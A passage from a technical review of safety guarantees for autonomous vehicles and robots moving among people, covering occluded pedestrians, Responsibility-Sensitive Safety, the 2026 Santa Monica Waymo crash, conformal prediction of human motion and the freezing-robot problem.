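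Reachable sets take much less computation than solving the game because the planner can compute them for one person at a time. They also lead to more cautious plans. A plan that avoids the whole set works even if the robot never observes the person again, whereas a solution to the game may depend on swerving at the right moment.

### Two plans with the same first move

A *contingency plan* restores some of the missing ability to react. It has a hopeful branch, for the case where nobody steps out, and a fallback branch, for the case where somebody does. The robot cannot yet tell which case it is in, so both branches must begin with the same actions. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues write this requirement as

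$$u_{k,s}=u_{k,s'} \quad \text{for all } k<\tau(s,s'),$$

where $u_{k,s}$ is the action at step $k$ in scenario $s$, and $\tau(s,s')$ is the first step at which the robot can tell scenarios $s$ and $s'$ apart.

Without this constraint, a planner could find the best path for each scenario and still have no usable plan. For a car approaching a parked van, the best path might be to drive past at full speed if nobody is behind the van and to brake now if somebody is. The constraint requires the planner to choose a single action for the next second, such as slowing down until the area behind the van is visible.

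The review contrasts this approach with *reactive* methods, which switch to a backup once something has gone wrong. A reactive method fails if the car is already in the inevitable failure set when the person appears. A contingency planner can avoid entering that set, but it plans only a limited time ahead, so every branch of the plan has to end in the safe set.

To keep a fallback available, the planner can look in each cycle for a hopeful plan whose first segment ends in a state that still has a fallback. If it finds one, the vehicle drives that segment. Otherwise, the vehicle carries out the fallback from the previous cycle. A vehicle that starts with a fallback therefore always has one, as long as other people stay within the assumed limits. SafeRTS uses the same idea when it requires a known path to a refuge.

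Zheng, Yang and colleagues apply this approach to road junctions where buildings or other vehicles block the view. Their planner optimises an exploration path and a fallback path together, and it ran in real time in simulations and on a one-tenth-scale model car. It assumes that hidden vehicles drive at a constant speed below some maximum, so it does not account for hidden drivers who accelerate.

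### Driving over a blind crest

In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (July 2026), Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova combine these ideas in a planner for vehicles with a limited view. They cite three accidents from 2023 and 2024 in which a driverless Waymo car collided with a cyclist or a car hidden behind another vehicle.

Their planner builds a tree of possible trajectories and tests each piece against two conditions. The "hope" condition requires the car to avoid everyone it can see, assuming they move as predicted and nobody new appears. The "prepare" condition requires that the car can still brake to a stop from the end of the piece without touching the reachable set of anyone, seen or hidden. The planner keeps the best-scoring trajectories that pass both tests and extends them. It plans five seconds ahead and replans every 0.2 seconds.

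The test used a simulated single-lane road with a crest. The car has a target speed of 15 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its view shrinks from 50 metres to 15 as it nears the top. At 15 m/s the car needs 25.5 metres to stop, including one planning cycle of delay, so at that speed over the crest it might not stop in time for a stationary car just out of sight. With a view of 15 metres, the fastest safe speed is about 11.3 m/s.

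Nyberg and colleagues ran three variants of the planner, once with a free road and once with a stationary car hidden behind the crest.

| Variant | Free road | Hidden car |
|---|---|---|
| Hope condition only | keeps close to 15 m/s | cannot stop in time |
| Hope condition plus a safety filter | brakes hard after about two seconds, then speeds up until the filter intervenes again | stops just in time |
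| Hope and prepare conditions throughout the plan | slows down early, with no intervention | stops in time |

The second variant is as safe as the third on this road, but its planner ignores the filter. It keeps proposing speeds that the filter rejects, and passengers feel an emergency stop for a car that may not exist. The third variant plans around the limit from the start.

The guarantee requires that the car starts with a safe fallback and that the computed reachable sets include everything that can happen. The car must also detect everything in its line of sight, and hidden drivers must follow the traffic rules used to limit their reachable sets. To allow for imperfect sensors, Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating a strip at the edge of the visible area as hidden. The evidence is also thin. Testing on one lane with a known crest and no pedestrians shows how the method behaves, but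 not how often it would fail in a city.

### The hidden pedestrian

A pedestrian between parked cars is a harder case than a car behind a crest, because the distance at which the driver first sees them can be very short. Suppose a car travelling at speed $v$ reacts after a delay $\rho$ and then brakes at a rate $b$. It can stop within a distance $D$ if

$$v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_{\max} = -b\rho + \sqrt{b^2\rho^2 + 2bD}.$$

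A car doing 17 mph (7.6 m/s) needs 6.4 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay. The table shows the highest speed from which the car can stop within each of several distances, and how long it takes to drive a 500-metre street at that speed. The delay and braking rate are illustrative.

| Distance at which the person appears | Highest safe speed | Time for 500 metres |
|---|---|---|
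| 1 m | 2.2 m/s (5 mph) | 3.8 minutes |
| 3 m | 4.7 m/s (11 mph) | 1.8 minutes |
| 6.4 m | 7.6 m/s (17 mph) | 1.1 minutes |
| 10 m | 9.9 m/s (22 mph) | 0.8 minutes |

Driving further from the parked cars gives the car more time to respond if a child runs out. If the child runs at 3 m/s, each extra metre of sideways distance adds a third of a second, in which a car at 7.6 m/s travels 2.5 metres.

A planner that assumes someone may be standing in every gap would have to drive along many city streets at little more than walking pace. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* that a car required to be completely safe may be unable to move until it has seen the whole hidden area. They limit the probability of a collision instead. Their method simulates many pedestrians at a junction where the view is blocked to estimate the car's chance of staying safe, given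 its current position and speed. It then restricts the car's acceleration to keep this chance from falling below a chosen level.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator. The result depends on how often simulated pedestrians step into the road and how they move. On real streets, both vary with the time of day, for example between 8:30 a.m. and noon outside a school.

### The Santa Monica crash

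On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, set out the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving north with nobody inside. It was about 8:30 a.m., the weather was clear and the road was dry. Five vehicles were queueing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth, walked to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph. It braked, but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance.

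The speed limit at that point, in a school zone, was 25 mph. A 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet earlier.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report, a trade publication, pointed out that this figure was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

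Waymo's comparison is about reactions and takes the approach speed as given. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, disputed that starting point in Axios' *Robot vs. human*. He argued that a careful human driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off in advance, or taken another route, and so would not have needed a panic stop. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, defended the car's driving. He said Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have done much more harm.

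Waymo's figures show how much the approach speed mattered. Suppose a second car had seen the girl at the same distance and braked after the same delay and at the same steady rate, but from a lower speed $w$. It would have covered less ground before braking, and if $w^2 \le 17^2 - 6^2$, it would have needed no more room to stop than the real car used in slowing from 17 to 6 mph. So it would have stopped before the point of impact from any speed up to about 15.9 mph. For Waymo's modelled human, who is still doing 14 mph on contact, the same calculation gives 9.6 mph.

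So a car still driving at the earlier limit of 15 mph would probably have stopped in time. This supports Koopman's view that speed deserved as much attention as reflexes, but it relies on hindsight, because no planner could have predicted how far away a child would appear. With the illustrative figures above, if a child appeared three metres in front of a car driving at 15 mph, the car would still be moving at more than 12 mph when it hit them.

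The road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car drove cautiously enough, given the drop-off hour and the children nearby. NHTSA described the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB, which has video from the car and from a school camera, says it was in the queue. The NTSB released its account on 3 March 2026. In September the account was still preliminary and the NTSB had made no finding on the probable cause.

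### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Whether 17 mph was too fast depends on what a driver may assume about people out of sight. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) try to write such assumptions down in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

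Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) starts from the example of a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway. Nothing the car does can stop the others from swerving into it, so a car that had to rule out every collision could never drive there. Human drivers are held to a weaker legal standard. They owe others a *duty of care*, which means taking reasonable precautions against reasonably likely mistakes. RSS turns this duty into formulas meant to ensure that the car never causes a collision, though it may still be in one.

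The basic formula gives the distance that a car must keep from the one in front:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\;\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. In the worst case, the front car brakes at its maximum rate $b_{\max}$ while the rear car accelerates at rate $a$ throughout its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at the gentler rate $b_{\min}$. The formula subtracts the front car's stopping distance from the rear car's.

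*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives example values of $\rho = 0.3$ s, $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s². With these values, the required gap is 18.4 metres when both cars are travelling at 50 km/h. It would be 30.5 metres if the front car could stop instantly.

A car closer than this must make the *proper response*, which is to start braking at $b_{\min}$ or harder within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Hasuo proves that this prevents a collision by checking the gap at only two moments. The gap may grow at first, but because the front car brakes harder than the rear one, once the gap starts shrinking it keeps shrinking until the rear car has stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, and the formula ensures that it is positive at both.

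RSS extends these rules to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. For someone standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a delay of half a second and at most 2 m/s² of acceleration and braking. The person could then move half a metre before stopping, so cars must be able to stop outside that radius. By the same formula, someone running at 10 km/h could move about 5 metres before stopping. (The paper gives roughly 15, which does not follow from its stated parameters.) At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, a car may assume that they will wait. If they step out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake, but under RSS it is not responsible for hitting them if they step out later than that.

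### What a car may assume about others

Human drivers, unlike the shielded cars described earlier, aren't guaranteed to brake in a particular way, so RSS replaces the guarantee with a duty. Each road user must behave reasonably and may rely on the others to do the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that nobody collides if everyone follows the rules.

This approach lets a car check its distance from each road user separately and obey the strictest resulting limit, so it does not have to consider every combination of positions. The assumptions are numbers, so regulators can debate and change them. Hasuo adds that after a crash, investigators can ask who broke the rules, which would make manufacturers' liability easier to predict.

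But the numbers are hard to choose. If the front car in the example can really brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the worst case requires a gap of 20.9 metres, and a car following 18.4 metres behind may hit it while obeying RSS. A very high value of $b_{\max}$ would prevent this but make every car keep its distance as if the one ahead could stop almost instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because they determine what drivers may assume about one another.

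Hidden pedestrians show more clearly what RSS gives up. Its general rule is that a car must allow for a road user at any speed in every hidden spot, except where this would be unreasonable. One of the paper's examples is a child behind a parked car, and there it lets the car assume that the child will not jump into the road. Under that assumption, a car could pass a queue outside a school at 17 mph, hit a child who runs out, and not be responsible. (Waymo's car need not have used these rules, so this does not explain what it did.)

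RSS can assume different maximum speeds for hidden road users in different locations, but it provides no method for choosing those speeds. A regulator could, for example, require cars near schools to expect a running child, which would restrict the cars to the low speeds in the table above.

Assigning blame is also a poor substitute for preventing accidents when one party is a child. A duty of care depends on both parties knowing the rules and following them, and a nine-year-old cannot be relied on to do either. RSS requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, even when someone else is at fault. But this rule helps only if the car has enough room to brake or swerve, and RSS lets the car drive as if nobody will step out, so it may be going too fast to have that room.

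### Machine-checked proofs

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved that cars obeying the RSS rules for distances along a lane do not collide, whether they drive in the same direction or towards each other. They used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining computer decisions with continuous motion, so the result has been tested more strictly than a proof on paper. For cars driving in the same direction, the key step is to show that the point where the rear car could stop always stays behind the point where the front car could. The proof covers only motion along the lane, so it does not extend to cutting in or to a pedestrian crossing from the side.

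It also does not cover responsibility. Hasuo argues that the proper response satisfies the principles of RSS, such as not cutting in recklessly, but calls the argument informal because the principles have no exact definition.

Strauss and Mitsch also derive monitors from their model. These compare the cars' observed motion with the motion the proof allows. If the front car brakes harder than $b_{\max}$, the monitor can report that the proof no longer applies, but by then the car behind may already be too close to stop.

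## Predicting people with a measured error

A planner that considers only physical limits has to assume that someone strolling to a bus stop might sprint in any direction. Few people do, and recordings of pedestrians show how they usually move. A planner can use this information to estimate how likely each movement is, then avoid the places where people will probably be instead of everywhere they could be. This frees a lot of space, but the robot's safety then depends on knowing how often its predictions are wrong, and by how much.

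### Noisily rational people

A widely used model assumes that people more or less pursue a goal. It scores each action by how well it serves the goal, and makes better actions exponentially more likely. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, write the probability that a person at position $x$ takes action $u$ as

$$P(u \mid x;\beta,\theta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u;\theta)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u';\theta)}}.$$

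Here $\theta$ is the goal and $Q$ is the score. If $\beta$ is zero, every action is equally likely. The larger $\beta$ is, the more likely the person is to choose the best action. People who follow this rule are called *noisily rational*.

In the paper's walking example, $Q$ is minus the sum of the next step's length and the straight-line distance from there to the goal. Suppose the goal is 10 metres ahead and the person takes a one-metre step in one of four directions. A step ahead scores −10, a step sideways about −11.05 and a step back −12.

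| $\beta$ | Ahead | Left | Right | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| 1 | 54% | 19% | 19% | 7% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 0.003% | 0.003% | almost 0 |

### Losing confidence in the model

Researchers usually interpret $\beta$ as a measure of how rational a person is. Fisac and colleagues interpret it as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. Someone who steps round a coffee spill is behaving rationally, but if the robot cannot see the spill, its model does not account for the detour. Their robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever the person moves.

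With only two candidate values, 0.05 and 10, one step sideways multiplies the odds of the low value over the high one by about 9,000. A step ahead multiplies the odds in favour of the high value by only 3.8, so about seven steps ahead cancel one sidestep. The robot therefore becomes cautious at once but becomes less cautious slowly. It also gives old observations less weight, because a person's behaviour may change.

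To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone, which rejected any position with a collision probability above 1%. They compared this adaptive drone with two others whose $\beta$ stayed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people had to avoid a spill, the adaptive drone usually kept further away from them than the other two did, and reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, all three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

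The 1% limit effectively applies to each moment of a flight rather than to the whole flight, because the planner saves time by using the highest collision probability at any single moment as the total risk. If ten moments each carry a 0.9% risk, and no two of the possible collisions would occur in the same case, the planner estimates the risk at 0.9% when it is really 9%. Fisac and colleagues accept that the estimate is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

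Low confidence doesn't always make the robot cautious enough either. With $\beta$ at zero, the modelled person picks a new random direction at every step. In the four-direction example, the chance of four left steps in a row is 1 in 256, or 0.4%, so a planner with a 1% limit treats the spot four steps to the left as free. But someone heading for a bench on the left that the robot doesn't know about will go left every time.

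*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster way to make the same kind of prediction, by simulating thousands of possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. The program can update its prediction for one person about 125 times a second. Lu and colleagues tried it on a real robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with up to five people. At first, the predictions filled most of the free floor, so the robot was too cautious. They fixed this by ruling out fast movement for anyone standing still, which frees space but doesn't account for a person who suddenly runs. They also saw near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour.

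### Conformal prediction

A model of behaviour does not reveal how wrong its own predictions are. *Conformal prediction* measures this directly from past errors. It works with any predictor, from a neural network to a rule that extends a person's current path in a straight line. The method has five steps:

1. Collect $N$ recorded runs that played no part in training the predictor.
2. Let the predictor forecast each run, and note its largest error, in metres, at any moment of the run.
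3. Sort these $N$ errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$, and take the error with rank $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the radius. The brackets mean rounding up.
5. Predict the new person's path, and plan a route that stays outside a circle of this radius around each predicted position.

The method requires the new run to be *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that shuffling all $N+1$ runs would not change their joint distribution. The new run's error is then equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in the ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the error with rank $q$ is at least $q/(N+1)$, and the formula picks $q$ so that this bound is at least $1-\alpha$. The argument does not depend on how people move or how good the predictor is, although a poor predictor produces a larger radius.

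| Recorded runs | Acceptable failure rate | Rank | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5% | 95 | the 95th error |
| 19 | 5% | 19 | the largest error |
| 18 | 5% | 19 | infinite, as there is no 19th error |
| 999,999 | one in a million | 999,999 | the largest error |

A finite radius requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ runs, so a failure rate of one in a million requires about a million runs. If each run lasts five seconds, that is 58 days of continuous recording. Cutting one long walk into thousands of overlapping clips does not help much, because the clips record nearly the same movement.

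If 99 runs give a radius of 0.8 metres, the robot has to avoid a circle of two square metres at each moment. The reachable set after four seconds, limited only by a top speed of 2 m/s, covers about 200 square metres.

The 95% is also an average over all the sets of runs the designer might have collected. About one in six sets of 99 independent runs gives a radius that contains the person's path less than 93% of the time. More runs reduce this variation.

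*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner built on this method and demonstrates it on a simulated self-driving car at a junction full of pedestrians.

### The premises

Exchangeability fails if the recordings show weekday commuters and the robot works at a Saturday market. It can also fail if people respond to the robot, so *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2025) explicitly assumes that they don't.

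The error score also has to cover the whole path. Using the largest error in each run does this, but it gives the same radius for the next half second as for the end of the prediction, when errors are usually larger. Yang and colleagues compute a separate radius for each of $H$ future moments and allow a failure rate of only $\alpha/H$ at each. With 12 moments and a total failure rate of 5%, this takes at least 239 runs, compared with 19 for a single radius.

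A planner that allows the full $\alpha$ at every moment has a much weaker guarantee. The planner in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) searches for a route through places and times together. For each place and moment, it finds the distance to the nearest predicted person and computes the share of recorded runs whose prediction error was smaller than that distance. This share is its confidence that the place will be free. It merges consecutive safe moments at a place into one interval to keep the search small. When two routes are equally fast, it chooses the one with higher confidence.

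Liang and colleagues prove that if each of $k$ steps has a failure rate of $\alpha$, the total failure rate is at most $k\alpha$. At 5% per step, this bound reaches 100% after 20 steps and no longer guarantees anything. Their formula also slightly overstates confidence, because it divides by $N$ instead of $N+1$. With 18 runs, a place beyond every recorded error gets a confidence of 100%, but the ranking argument supports only 18/19, or about 95%. They illustrate the planner with example routes and do not report collision rates.

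The last premise is that a route outside all the circles exists. In a dense crowd, the circles may cover the whole floor, and the theorem doesn't cover what the robot should do then. Adding people can also raise the risk that someone leaves their circles. If each of ten people has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 50%. Liang and colleagues avoid adding up these chances by using the largest error over everyone in the scene as the score. Yang and colleagues' planner saves computing time by ignoring people who seem to pose a negligible risk, so its guarantee covers only the people it takes into account.

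### A child among adults

Even if every premise holds, the guarantee is an average over everyone the robot meets. Suppose 2% of them are children, who dart about, and the rest are adults. A radius that contains 97% of the adults' paths and none of the children's has an average coverage of 95%, so it meets the guarantee without protecting any of the children.

A designer can calibrate a separate radius for children. This takes at least 19 recorded runs of children for a 5% failure rate, and at least 99 for 1%. The robot then has to recognise children, which it can't do while a parked car hides them. Children also differ from one another, and the same child moves differently outside a playground. Every narrower group needs its own recordings, and there are none of the specific child the robot meets in a given street.

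### Correcting the radius during operation

A robot cannot know in advance that Saturday's crowd will differ from the recordings, but it can observe its own errors as they happen. *Adaptive* conformal prediction adjusts the radius $r$ after every observation:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t + \gamma\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the person was outside the circle and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the correction. With $\gamma = 0.1$ metres and $\alpha = 5\%$, the radius grows by 9.5 centimetres after a miss and shrinks by half a centimetre after a hit, so 19 hits balance one miss. Adding up the corrections over $T$ steps gives

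$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \alpha + \frac{r_{T+1}-r_1}{\gamma T}.$$

As long as the radius stays within some range, the last term shrinks to zero no matter how people behave. If the radius has changed by at most two metres, the miss rate after 1,000 steps is within two percentage points of the target. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) applied adaptive conformal prediction to robot planning. Liang and colleagues switch to an adaptive method when a statistical test shows that recent errors no longer resemble the recorded ones.

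The adaptive version does not require exchangeability, but it guarantees only a long-run error rate. A robot whose circles are right for 57 minutes in an empty hall and wrong for three minutes in a crowd still meets its 5% error target. The method also corrects the circles only after a miss, which may be too late to protect the person.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, tested how well adaptive estimates work when a minority of people behave unlike the rest. A simulated robot had to cross a 12-by-12-metre area among 20 people. It learned by constrained reinforcement learning, with a penalty for entering the circles around people's predicted positions. Yao and colleagues then let 20% of the people move at up to 2 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal.

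| Method | Usual crowd | 20% rushing |
|---|---|---|
| SafeCrowdNav, an earlier learned method | 89.1% | 69.7% |
| Learning without error estimates | 92.7% | 74.2% |
| Error estimates as an input only | 94.1% | 77.0% |
| Error estimates as an input and a constraint | 96.9% | 87.2% |

The full method's performance dropped the least, but its collision rate still rose from 2.9% to 12.8%. It was also slower, averaging 17.5 seconds per trip in the usual crowd, compared with 12.9 for the version without error estimates. The estimates helped little until the designers penalized the robot for ignoring them.

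An adaptive radius can also grow so large that the robot gets nowhere. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, address this by separating planning from checking. Their planner first treats the circles as areas to avoid if possible, so it always finds some route. It then checks the route against the circles as strict limits. If the route fails, the robot checks a short list of alternatives, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If these fail too, it brakes and records that it had no certified action. Guo and colleagues prove that the share of steps on which the robot is too close to someone is at most

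$$\delta + r_T + \text{share with an undetected person} + \text{share with no certified action},$$

where $\delta$ is the target error rate and $r_T$ here is an allowance for the time the correction takes to settle, not a radius. The robot can count the steps without a certified action, but it cannot count the people it failed to detect. The allowance $r_T$ shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If its tuning constant is 1, it is still about 13 percentage points after an hour at 50 steps per second.

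In simulated crowds of 4 to 12 people, CoCoNav reached its goal in at least 80% of trials in every setting and collided in at most 10%. The planner from *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* had few collisions, but against an oncoming crowd of eight it averaged 102 seconds, compared with CoCoNav's 39, and never arrived within the time limit. In a separate test with a changed crowd, its adaptive radius repeatedly became infinite. Each setting had only ten trials, so a difference of ten percentage points represents one trial.

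### Controlling the size of the error

Conformal prediction counts a miss of one centimetre the same as a miss of one metre. *Conformal risk control* limits the average of a chosen loss instead, such as the distance by which an error exceeds the safety margin $\lambda$. The loss must never exceed some maximum $B$, and must not increase when the margin grows. From $n$ recorded cases with losses $L_i$, the designer takes the smallest margin that satisfies

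$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 99 cases, a maximum loss of one metre and a limit of five centimetres, the recorded losses can total at most four metres. This allows four errors to exceed the margin by a metre each, or all 99 to exceed it by four centimetres each. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the rule gives the same radius as conformal prediction.

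Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues use conformal risk control to set the margin of a robot's safety filter (*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, 2026). The filter limits how fast the gap between the robot and a person may shrink, and the limit is stricter when they are closer. Whether an action meets the limit depends on what the person does next, so the filter adds a margin for errors in predicting this. The researchers calibrate the margin on simulated encounters and train a small neural network to adjust it to the situation. Successive moments of an encounter are not exchangeable, so they use a weighted form of the method that gives recent moments more influence.

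They ran 500 simulated trips through crowds, with people's movements drawn from a model trained on real pedestrians.

| Filter | Collisions | Safety condition violated | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for prediction error | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Margin adjusted to the situation | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

The adjusted margin prevented most collisions while still letting the robot make progress. But the theorem is meant to keep the safety condition satisfied with 99% probability at each step, and Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot did not meet this target. They attribute this to errors in the neural network, which the theorem does not cover. Even meeting the 99% target at every step would guarantee little over an 80-step encounter.

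### One dangerous failure per million hours

Factories need far lower failure rates. Designers of robots that work alongside people commonly aim for a level of the ISO 13849-1 safety standard that allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a robot arm that watches people through cameras could reach that level.

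The system predicts the positions of 13 joints of a person's body at 10 moments over the next 0.4 seconds. Conformal prediction puts a sphere around each predicted joint, with a target coverage of 99.99%. It scores each prediction by dividing the error by the predictor's estimate of its uncertainty, so the spheres grow when the camera's view is poor. Every four milliseconds, a shield checks whether the robot arm could stop without touching any region the person might occupy. If it couldn't, the shield falls back on the last plan that passed.

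Each of the 130 spheres can miss 0.01% of the time, so up to 1.3% of predictions can fail in at least one sphere, and in the tests 1.3% did. At 900,000 checks per hour, about 11,700 predictions fail every hour. The low rate of dangerous failures comes from the next step, because a failed prediction is dangerous only if the arm then touches the person.

To estimate how often this happens, Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions and moments around a simulated arm. Four of these replays led to contact. Allowing for chance in both steps, they put the rate of dangerous failures at no more than 0.95 per million hours, with 99.999% confidence.

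| Method | Predictions that fail somewhere | Typical volume to avoid | Bound on dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed of 2 m/s in any direction | 0.29% | 0.686 m³ | 0.16 |
| One conformal threshold for the whole prediction | 0.046% | 0.413 m³ | 0.02 |
| A conformal threshold per joint and moment | 1.3% | 0.090 m³ | 0.95 |
| The predictor's own uncertainty, uncalibrated | 18% | 0.011 m³ | 16,100 |

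The last row shows that without calibration, the bound is one dangerous failure every 62 hours, so measuring errors is valuable. The second row, which follows the whole-path rule, is about 50 times safer than the third, but the robot has to avoid more than four times the volume.

The figure of 0.95 leaves almost no room for error in its assumptions. In the simulation, the person is in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. If the risk grows in proportion, a worker who spends 23 minutes per hour there faces about ten times the rate. Thumm and colleagues also removed recordings of people moving faster than 2 m/s.

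The calibration data came from half of one person's recordings, and the test data came from one other person. On this second person, individual spheres missed 0.016% of the time instead of the intended 0.01%. A monitor meant to catch unfamiliar inputs removed only 2 of the 436 failed predictions. Thumm and colleagues describe their result as necessary but not sufficient for certification, since the standard also sets requirements for hardware and software, and their system has no backup if a component fails. They plan to repeat the evaluation with a larger and more varied set of human movements.

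## People who react to the machine

The guarantees of conformal prediction fail if people respond to the robot, and most people do. They step aside for it, wait for it or hurry past in front of it. An upper limit on walking speed still holds when people react, but a planner that uses only this limit ignores that they often make room. Another approach is to model how people's behaviour depends on what the robot does.

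### The freezing robot problem

Suppose a robot half a metre wide meets four people walking side by side down a corridor three metres wide. Each person takes up half a metre, which leaves five gaps of 20 centimetres. A planner that has to avoid everyone's predicted position finds no way through.

*Frozone* (2020) describes this *freezing robot problem* as a situation in which the collision-avoidance software calculates that every possible velocity may lead to a collision, so the robot stops or swings back and forth. *Frozone* predicts where the robot might freeze and steers it around that area, which works only if there is space to go around.

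Trautman and Krause (2010) studied the problem of robots freezing in crowds in *Unfreezing the robot*, and Trautman (2013) proves in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better predictions of individual people cannot solve it in general. Many researchers tried to make those predictions more precise because uncertainty is an obvious possible cause. The region where each person might be grows with every step into the future, until the regions cover the floor.

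The proof assumes perfect predictions of everyone's future path. The robot must then fit its own path into the remaining space. Each additional person takes up more of the floor, so the robot's best path gets worse until no free path is left. Uncertainty can only add to the problem. In the corridor, the gaps are too narrow even if the planner predicts all four paths to the millimetre.

People get past such groups every day because the group makes room. If the four people close the other gaps to 10 centimetres, one gap widens to 60 and the robot fits through. The "exact" predictions were wrong because they described what people would do if the robot were not there. The proof does not show that modelling cooperation always produces a path, since people in a packed lift cannot make room.

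### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman's alternative treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts everyone's path jointly. Let $f_R$ be the robot's path, $f_1,\dots,f_n$ the people's paths and $z$ the observations so far. The model is

$$p(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n\mid z)=\frac{1}{Z}\;\psi(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n)\;\prod_{i} p(f_i\mid z_i),$$

where the product includes the robot and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each $p(f_i\mid z_i)$ is an ordinary prediction for one individual. The function $\psi$ makes combinations of paths less likely if they bring people too close together. For every pair and every moment, it contributes a factor of

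$$1-\alpha\, e^{-d^2/2h^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two. With $\alpha=0.99$ and $h=0.5$ metres, the factor is 0.01 for two people in the same spot, 0.40 at half a metre and 0.99 at one and a half metres.

About ten times per second, the planner samples combinations of paths, finds the most probable combination and moves the robot along the robot's path in that combination. In the corridor, a combination in which the group opens a gap and the robot passes through can score higher than one in which everybody walks straight on.

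Searching all combinations is impractical. Trautman (2017) estimates in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* that covering them takes on the order of $2^{2nT}$ samples for $n$ agents and $T$ steps, or about $10^{30}$ for five agents and ten steps. The 2013 planner considered only the five people most likely to collide with the robot, and used a sampling method that can miss the best combination.

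### The dining-hall trial

Trautman tested the idea in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime. The robot had to travel six metres through the crowd at up to 0.3 metres per second, while overhead cameras tracked the diners. Signs warned them about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave. Trautman stopped the robot and counted the run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding a collision.

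| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions, several possible goals per person | 126 | 63% |
| Joint prediction, one goal per person | 89 | 28% |
| Joint prediction, several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% |

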